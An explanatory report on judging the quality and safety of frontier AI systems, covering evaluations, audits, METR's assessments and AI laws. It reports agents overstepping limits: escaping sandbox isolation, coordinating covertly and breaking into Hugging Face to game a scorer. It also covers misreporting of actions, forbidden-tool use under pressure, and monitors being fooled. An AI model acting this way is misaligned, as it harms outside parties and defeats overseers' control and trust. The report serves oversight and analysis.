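# How auditors and regulators can judge the overall quality and safety of frontier AI systems

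## What is being judged when a frontier AI system is called good or safe?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while it stays within a year of the best performance on a broad suite of capability tests. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and the same technology drives "agents", programs that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers, the companies that train the models inside these systems, make claims about how good and safe the systems are. Regulators, auditors, buyers and insurers must decide how far to rely on those claims, but they have no agreed measure of goodness or safety. An assessor is anyone outside the developer who judges a system.

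### How a model comes to behave as it does

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, so an engineer who wants to know why a lift stopped between floors can read the controller's code and compare it with the specification. A frontier model has no comparable code to read. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce those weights.

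Developers begin by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later outputs should be more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not yet specialised for any task. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding both outputs that people prefer and answers that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. They alternate between training and testing until the test results satisfy them.

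A frontier AI system learns its behaviour from training data, so nobody writes down what it will do with a given request. Developers may describe the behaviour they want, but training only pushes the model's weights towards it, and they have to find out afterwards how close they came.

An assessor therefore learns about a frontier AI system mostly by running it and observing what it does. Success on a hard task does not imply success on an easier one, though a student who passes a hard exam will almost certainly pass an easy one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", because leading systems answered expert-level science questions but failed to count the objects in a picture. Some of those weaknesses may have gone since the report's evidence closed in December 2025, but the general unevenness matters more than the specific examples. The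 same report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

### Models, systems, evaluations, audits

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, together with its instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content controls. The distinction matters when judging quality or safety because every added part changes behaviour. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents makes the system safer than the model alone, while software that lets the model browse, remember and run code makes it more capable and possibly more dangerous.

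An evaluation is a test or study of what a model or system can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The result of an evaluation can simply be that a system completed 40% of a set of tasks, whereas an auditor has to judge whether the developer met a standard or told the truth. To do that, the auditor may run evaluations, read internal records or confirm how much computing power went into training. People in the field use "evaluation" more loosely. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some of what people call evaluations assess a company's safety protocols rather than its models.

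The rest of this report also distinguishes between capability (what a model is able to do) and propensity (what it tends to do). For example, a locksmith has the capability to open most front doors on a street but not the propensity to do so.

Capabilities and propensities also affect success differently, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically. The usual model of ability in educational testing gives the probability of success on a task as P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now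 the strength of the propensity and A scales the peak to 1. Success is most likely when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the even chance of $30 is the best choice on average. A system with too little risk aversion may try for the $500 instead, and one with too much may settle for the $10.

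Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted the behaviour of six families of language models better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. Their experiments tested mild traits, such as a preference for red over blue, rather than dangerous conduct. They used deliberately easy multiple-choice questions, and another language model estimated how strong each trait should be. Auditors can still score ability on the rule that higher is better, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak, so someone has to decide which range is good for each task.

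*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested behaviour closer to dangerous conduct. It gave models 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying or deploying itself outside human control). Each task came with two tools that could do the work, one permitted and one that the instructions warned against. The permitted tool always returned an error. Messages then raised the pressure step by step, with nearer deadlines and more senior senders. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2% of scenarios before any pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79% by the end. o4-mini's rate of forbidden-tool use rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings.

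These scores are for 2025 models. They describe an agent whose legitimate route has failed, and a single lapse at any stage counts against it, so they don't measure how often models misbehave in daily use. But both tools were equally easy to operate, so skill can't explain the differences between models. Sehwag and colleagues also found general capability "largely decoupled" from the tendency to misuse the tools, so a developer can't make a model behave well simply by making it more capable.

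### Quality and safety

Quality covers usefulness, accuracy and reliability (whether the system performs consistently). Safety means an acceptably low risk of harm in a stated use with stated safeguards. This definition follows the engineering tradition. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives that tradition's dominant definition as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Because safety depends on the use and the safeguards, the same chatbot may be safe for drafting advertisements but unsafe for advising a nurse on doses.

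People also disagree about which harms count. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with damage to health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli describe how "safety", when applied to AI, came to include systemic injustice, human extinction and milder harms to mental wellbeing, and they find no consensus on what a safe AI system is. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and leaves deliberate attacks to the separate field of security. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against reserving the term for future catastrophes and would include work to reduce any harm from AI. If safety covers only unintended harm, an assessor could call a system safe even though a criminal could easily use it for fraud. That seems too narrow for frontier systems, and Brundage and colleagues include intentional misuse among the four kinds of risk an audit should cover, along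 with unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction.

Quality and safety overlap, since a false medical answer is both a poor answer and a hazard, but one can improve while the other gets worse. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It carried on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. These findings come from OpenAI's own tests, as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described them.

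It makes sense that the gain and the loss arrived together, because persistence is good when the obstacle is a bug but bad when it is a missing permission. Persistence therefore has a good range, of the kind Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe, and training can push a system past it. OpenAI seems to think it can correct the fault. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model for later versions and reward the right behaviour in further training. The opposite failure is a system that refuses every request, which does no direct harm but which nobody would call good.

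### Three questions inside one verdict

Judging whether a frontier AI system is good enough and safe enough to release involves a question of fact (what does the system do, and how often?), a question about a threshold (how much risk is acceptable?) and a question about weights (how much of one good thing should we give up for another?).

Testing can answer only the question of fact, and only in part. Suppose perfect tests showed that an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 2,000. Two people could accept that figure and still disagree about whether it is too high, without either being mistaken, because one minds such failures more than the other. Tests can inform the other two questions. For example, they can show that a stricter filter would halve the harmful answers but also block 3% of legitimate requests. They can't settle whether the added safety justifies blocking those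 requests. Fearnley and Habli argue that engineering in general has no universal standard of acceptable risk, and that decisions about acceptable risk involve value judgements.

The Astra decision involved all three questions. If OpenAI's tests were sound, it is a fact that the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which is a threshold, and that "there's a trade-off", which concerns weights. Because OpenAI ran the tests, set the bar and decided the trade-off, outsiders can't easily tell whether a later release reflects a better model or a lower bar. Separating the questions also helps show how to settle a dispute, since more testing may resolve a disagreement about facts, but a disagreement about thresholds needs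 someone with the standing to decide.

Weights deserve a worked example, because they look like a technicality. Take two invented systems, Alder and Birch, with scores out of 100.

| System | Capability | Reliability | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 75 | 55 |
| Birch | 70 | 80 | 85 |

A bank wants a coding assistant for a small team of vetted staff. It has little concern about misuse, so it puts 60% of the weight on capability, 30% on reliability and 10% on resistance to misuse. Alder gets 54 + 22.5 + 5.5 = 82, and Birch gets 42 + 24 + 8.5 = 74.5. A regulator considering release to the general public puts 20% on capability, 30% on reliability and 50% on resistance to misuse. Alder then gets 68 and Birch 80.5. The ranking reverses even though the underlying scores are the same and both sets of weights are reasonable. If reliability keeps its 30%, Alder leads only when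 capability's weight is above 45%.

The choice of test can also change the ranking without anyone noticing. If the regulator replaces the misuse test with an easier one on which Alder scores 92 and Birch 96, the regulator's own weights put Alder ahead, 86.5 to 86. The easier test narrows the gap on misuse from 30 points to 4, which has much the same effect as lowering the weight on misuse. Any index that averages several benchmarks into one number depends on choices like these. Under a threshold, by contrast, high capability can't make up for a low misuse score. If the regulator requires at least 60 for resistance to misuse on the original test, Alder fails.

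### Is "safe" a contested concept or a vague one?

People may disagree about what some words mean for deeper reasons. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship with no points system, in which one team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin, and each team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs plays the game best. He thought that people disagree about art, democracy and social justice in the same way. They use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, but can rank those parts differently. New circumstances can change what counts as success, and those who use the word know that others dispute their use. Argument cannot end the dispute, though each side has "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

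"Safe" meets much of that description. It is a term of approval with several parts, and Alder and Birch show what happens when people rank those parts differently. But Gallie added two conditions to separate contested concepts from merely confused ones. The rival users of the concept must all acknowledge a common exemplar, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that exemplar achieved. "Safe" fits these conditions poorly. Safety engineering could serve as the exemplar, but worries about extinction and about systemic injustice both lie outside its traditional scope, and it is far from obvious that the rivalry has improved anyone's practice.

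Much of the disagreement seems to come from imprecision. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept, the broad idea that most people share, from a conception, one detailed reading of it. In many disputes about AI safety, people use the same word for different conceptions. These disputes shrink once the parties specify the use, safeguards, harms and level of risk they mean. For example, evidence can support or refute the claim that a system is "safe for in-house coding, behind these filters, with less than this chance of a serious data leak." Experts, like other people, still disagree about which harms to include and how much weight to give them, and that disagreement does look like the kind Gallie described.

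### Who needs the verdict

A regulator decides for people who never chose the system, so its main concern is the threshold. It also needs to know that the safeguards a developer promised exist. A buyer is usually comparing products for one purpose and can add its own controls. The bank that picks Alder and the regulator that keeps it off the public market may agree about every test result. Buyers also want evidence they can show a court. Brundage and colleagues point out that the legal standard of care for deploying these systems is unsettled, and that a credible audit would let a company demonstrate reasonable care before anything goes wrong.

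To set premiums, insurers need to know how often losses will occur and how large they could be, so a ranking of products would be of little use to them. A small chance of an enormous loss might not worry a single customer, but it can ruin a company that has insured a thousand customers of the same model. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly characterised.

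Members of the public carry some of the risk whether or not they use the system, and they can do little to inspect it or contest its effects. They can't express their priorities by choosing a different product, because a cyberattack made possible by someone else's AI system can still affect them. Most of them also can't read a technical report. They depend on others to ask about the harms they would care about and to say openly how much of that risk is accepted on their behalf when a system is judged good or safe.

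## Should assessors judge the model, the product or the company, and how long does the verdict hold?

Alder and Birch each got one row of scores, but a real developer runs many models at once, builds several products from them, keeps some for its own staff and changes all of them often. An assessor must decide whether the verdict concerns the trained model, the product (the system as customers receive it) or the company that builds and runs both. Assessors have mostly examined one model at the time of its public release. Brundage and colleagues want them to start from the company instead, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole.

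### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error. They think frontier AI is especially prone to it because risks arise from how parts interact, many of those parts are secret and change quickly, and auditors easily end up examining what is simplest to understand instead of what is most dangerous. They describe four forms of the error.

Portfolio blindness occurs when an auditor examines a company's best-known or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Developers keep test versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that unreleased internal models were speeding up research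 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the autumn of 2026. Three of them had finished training between July and October. Even a faultless audit of Anthropic's public products could have missed all three.

Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but the tools, filters or settings around it change. Suppose an auditor clears a customer-service assistant in March, when it has no access to the web. In April the developer lets it browse and send emails, and loosens a filter that had blocked too many ordinary requests. The March findings are still accurate for the version the auditor tested, but nobody uses that version any more. The same mismatch can exist from the first day if the auditor tests a trial copy whose settings differ from the live product's.

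A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to run an investment fraud, yet a program could ask it in separate conversations for a friendly letter to pensioners, a payment page and a list of common objections with good replies. Each request looks ordinary, and the fraud emerges only when the program combines the answers. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. An assessor who simply adds up findings about components can therefore judge the system too harshly or too leniently.

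The last form is strong product security combined with weak internal security. A developer may check every customer's identity, limit request rates and watch for abuse, but store the model's weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor rated highly. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier developers that have lost AI research secrets to theft, and they suspect there are more.

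To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters because large training runs need many chips, so an auditor who can account for the chips has some chance of finding a model the company did not mention. Governance covers who may stop a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff cut corners. Examining it also helps an auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents, since someone under pressure to ship a product may have written them.

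### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the main assessment of companies so far. It covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop one.

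Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as a criminal investigator might.

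"Means" covers what harmful actions the agents could take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence, including six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task needed strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to predict what an opponent would do.

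To assess motive, METR asked whether agents might attempt harmful actions at all. It collected incidents from developers' published documents, private company reports and its own tests, where agents had sometimes cheated. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, a category that includes PropensityBench, and more to what agents had done during real work.

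Opportunity depends on whether the company's safeguards would stop an attempt. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitors could read their reasoning. Companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic and playing the part of an AI model could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the notes made along the way, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR judged that a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

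METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

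No test of a single model could have produced that conclusion, because the upper limit depends on what a company's staff would notice and how hard they would respond. The conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "company level" suggests, because it concerns only one kind of risk. It does not cover whether criminals can misuse the products, spies can steal the weights or users become addicted. It also judges four companies jointly, so an insurer could not use it to charge one of them more than another.

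METR disclosed the terms of its access. A company could leave the pilot without anyone saying so until it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't rule out a fifth participant that withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It lost some interesting supporting detail this way and didn't tell readers where. METR also held back some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected these choices.

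In return, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. METR stands by its conclusions. The central finding is already uncomfortable for all four companies, and the restraint METR describes probably matters less for that finding than for readers who want to know which company is the most careless.

### A break-in during testing

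A few months later, in July 2026, a model that OpenAI never released caused serious harm. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human had directed the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model, with some participation by GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

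OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the filters that stop customers from using its products for dangerous cyber work, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it first disclosed the incident on 21 July. It relied instead on isolation, under which the agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another. They got round both restrictions, found each other through a piece of shared internal infrastructure, and then entered outside systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

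OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, unpaid, with access to over a thousand unredacted records of what agents had thought and done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but they joined in because it might help the group.

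The outside investigators also found a different motive from the one OpenAI first gave. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make a fraudulent answer look legitimate. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not perform the check they were trying to defeat. The motive matters to an assessor because hiding the answers more securely would address the first one but do little about the second.

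An auditor examining OpenAI that spring could have made several abstraction errors. An audit of the public products would have missed the internal prototype, and an audit of each agent in its own isolated environment would have missed what 1,200 of them could do together. The public safeguards might well have passed inspection. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the guardrails on the company's products would have detected the activity as unsafe. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and even if it is correct, those guardrails were not protecting the place where the harm began. METR had been encouraged that spring to find that models' reasoning was readable, but this only helps if a person or program is reading it.

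Governance failed as well. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, but the leaders of the response did not know the significance of what the other team had seen, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several missed signals of this kind. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers.

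No test of the model could have revealed that two groups of employees each knew half of what had happened. The outside investigation didn't examine this either. OpenAI set the scope, which concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier warnings, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public therefore has independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how it failed to notice them.

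### How long a finding lasts

METR's assessment window closed in mid-March, and METR tentatively planned its next round for late 2026. In May and June, OpenAI began the training runs that led to the prototype. The model caused damage and OpenAI restricted access to it before the next round was due, so even an entirely correct March assessment would not have covered this model.

Brundage and colleagues would have every audit finding specify the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system, as well as which changes would require a new review. An auditor might write that version 4 of the assistant, with web access off and its March filters on, met a stated limit on harmful answers, rather than simply that "the assistant is safe". If the developer switches on web access, the finding lapses until someone reviews it. Certification in information security and aviation already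 works similarly, although an AI developer may change its product far more often than an airline changes its operations.

METR has begun to tie its verdicts to specific dates. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, it promised a new version of the review if later changes to the text materially affected its opinions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months later, and at least two newer internal models had finished training in the meantime.

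A reader would be wrong to take the July verdict as a statement about November. METR reduced this risk by publishing a second assessment on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about three months more current. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR was free to tell readers so, which it had not consistently done in the spring.

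A finding expires sooner when AI progresses faster. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of capability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). An auditor might clear a system because its abilities fall short of a danger threshold by a margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace. At the new pace, that margin would last a little over six months, or between just over four and eight months across the confidence interval. This assumes that the dangerous ability grows at the same rate as the general index, which it may not. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI with confidence, even over a period of months.

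Re-examining everything after every change would be impractical, so Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of review to the speed of change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor might examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review. Filters, settings and patterns of use change too fast for anything but automated monitoring, which would log each change and raise an alert when the system departs from what the auditor approved.

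If only public release triggers a review, a prototype like OpenAI's never gets one. A rule that also covered the start of large-scale internal use would, in principle, have required a review of it. So would a rule based on incidents, since the outage of early July was clearly an incident. But OpenAI treated it as one and still restarted the tests, so an incident rule also needs someone with the authority to keep the tests stopped until the cause is clear, preferably someone who is not waiting for the results.

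Monitoring has a similar weakness. A program can easily detect that a developer has replaced a filter, but it is much harder to judge whether the replacement matters. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should reopen an audit. If minor changes trigger too many alerts, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates and may learn to ignore the alerts. People with continuing access to a company can help judge which changes matter. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

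Unlike tests or settings, incident records show what agents did in real work, when no evaluator had written the scenario, and how quickly the company noticed. In OpenAI's records, for example, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. This suggests that giving agents an acceptable way to give up could help. When OpenAI rechecked old training records with improved monitoring, it also found that unauthorised communication between agents had been rising for some time.

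A company can only record the incidents it detects, so a developer with excellent monitoring may report 40 in a year while a careless one reports two. A regulator who ranked them by incident count would punish the wrong company. An auditor should also ask how each incident came to light and how long it had been going on. The Hugging Face break-in looks worse by those criteria than in a simple count, because the victim disclosed it four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

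### Why assessors still need to test single models

Model-level assessment is still useful, partly because it costs much less. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system, the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit, which also examines company practices, might cost $1 million or more, and the two highest levels could cost several million a year. With $3 million, a regulator could commission five to ten first-level audits or at most three second-level ones. Because findings expire, repeating a cheap test every quarter may sometimes be better than doing a thorough study every two years.

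Results for models are also easier to compare. An assessor can give five models the same tasks, tools and time limits, and repeat the tests on later versions. Companies differ in structure, record-keeping and what they let outsiders see, so two company assessments may differ because the assessors had different access.

Lawmakers also have a practical reason to prefer judging models. A statute can require developers to run named tests before releasing a model above some size, and a court can establish whether they did. A duty to maintain a good safety culture is much harder to define or enforce. But a duty tied to release doesn't cover what happens before release, which is when the July incident occurred. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring the same tests before internal use begins, though it would then have to define what counts as use.

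The right level depends on the claim being assessed. "This model cannot plan a serious cyberattack, even with expert help" is a claim about a model, and an assessor can test it without examining the developer's governance. The bank considering Alder needs to know about the product, with the filters and permissions its staff will have. A regulator judging whether a developer keeps its risks low needs evidence about the company, including more than good scores for its best-known model.

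The model matters most when the developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can run it on their own machines, remove its filters and connect it to whatever tools they like. The developer can't monitor these copies, or recall them if a later audit of the company finds a problem. The assessor therefore needs to test the bare model's capabilities before the weights are published.

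## Which standards can a system be held to today?

Assessors can pass or fail a model, product or company only by comparing their findings with a criterion. They can use four kinds of criteria: legal duties imposed by legislatures, technical standards published by standards bodies, voluntary accords signed by companies and governments, and safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

| Kind of criterion | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | What follows a failure |
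|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A legislature, though it often leaves the level of risk to the developer | A regulator or attorney general, sometimes with an outside auditor | Fines, orders, lawsuits |
| Technical standard | A committee sets the procedure, and the user usually sets the acceptable result | The user or a hired certifier | Loss of a certificate, if one exists |
| Voluntary accord | The signatories | Whoever the signatories choose | Bad publicity |
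| Developer's framework | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Whatever the framework prescribes, unless the developer rewrites it |

These kinds of standards overlap. For example, a law may require a developer to follow its own framework, and a court may then fine the developer for missing a threshold that the developer set.

### Europe's duties for the most capable models

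The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the company that provides such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

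None of these duties sets a maximum level of risk. A company that ran no adversarial tests, or hid a serious incident, has clearly failed to meet them. But if a company tested well, found a worrying ability and released the model with moderate safeguards, the Act has no figure for judging whether it did enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out detailed steps for meeting duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show this another way. Signatories to its safety chapter define tiers of risk by measurable features, such as what a model can do, and explain which tiers they would not accept. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error.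 Each company sets its own threshold, but must do so in advance and justify it to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. A developer may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer can also deter evaluators by offering poor access or strictly limiting what they may publish.

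The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can require access to a model so that it, or independent experts it appoints, can evaluate the model. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

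The Commission can use these powers to reject a company's own judgement of acceptable risk, but it would have to defend its view in court without a numerical limit on acceptable risk in the Act to rely on. The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and it is less clear how far they cover an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### State laws in America

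California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026).

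The framework must set out the thresholds the developer uses to identify such risks, and the developer must then follow the framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can therefore pass by following a lax framework and fail by falling short of a strict one, which gives lawyers a reason to advise vague wording.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was the only provision that a developer could have violated even if it had done all its paperwork correctly. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to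 California's.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 under SB 315. The auditor will check whether a developer complies with the law's safeguards, which is narrower than checking whether its systems are safe. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiations over the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the law is demanding, though the audits can still be useful, since the companies know which checks are workable.

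Two California bills on AI auditors and certifiers did not become law in 2025. SB 813, as introduced that year, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and that developers could use certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules of conduct, but would not have required developers to hire one. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described SB 53 as the state's frontier AI law.

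### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developers. Every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a framework, follow it and undergo an annual compliance audit. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a federally licensed verifier to continuously assess whether it achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

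The bill defines an acceptable level as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more ambitious than the state laws, because a developer could publish everything on time and still fail. But the test can also permit large risks. If a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and a catastrophe at $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. If the benefits are worth $200 billion, it passes at any chance below 20%. Few people would accept a nearly one-in-five chance of a trillion-dollar disaster in exchange for a very useful product, especially if they didn't use it themselves.

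The definition would also let a developer ignore cheap improvements. If a $10 million filter would halve the risk, a company whose benefits already exceed the risk could leave it out and still pass. American courts in negligence cases have often compared the cost of one more precaution with the harm it would prevent, and that comparison would favour the filter. Under either comparison, two honest verifiers could reach opposite verdicts, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe.

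The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

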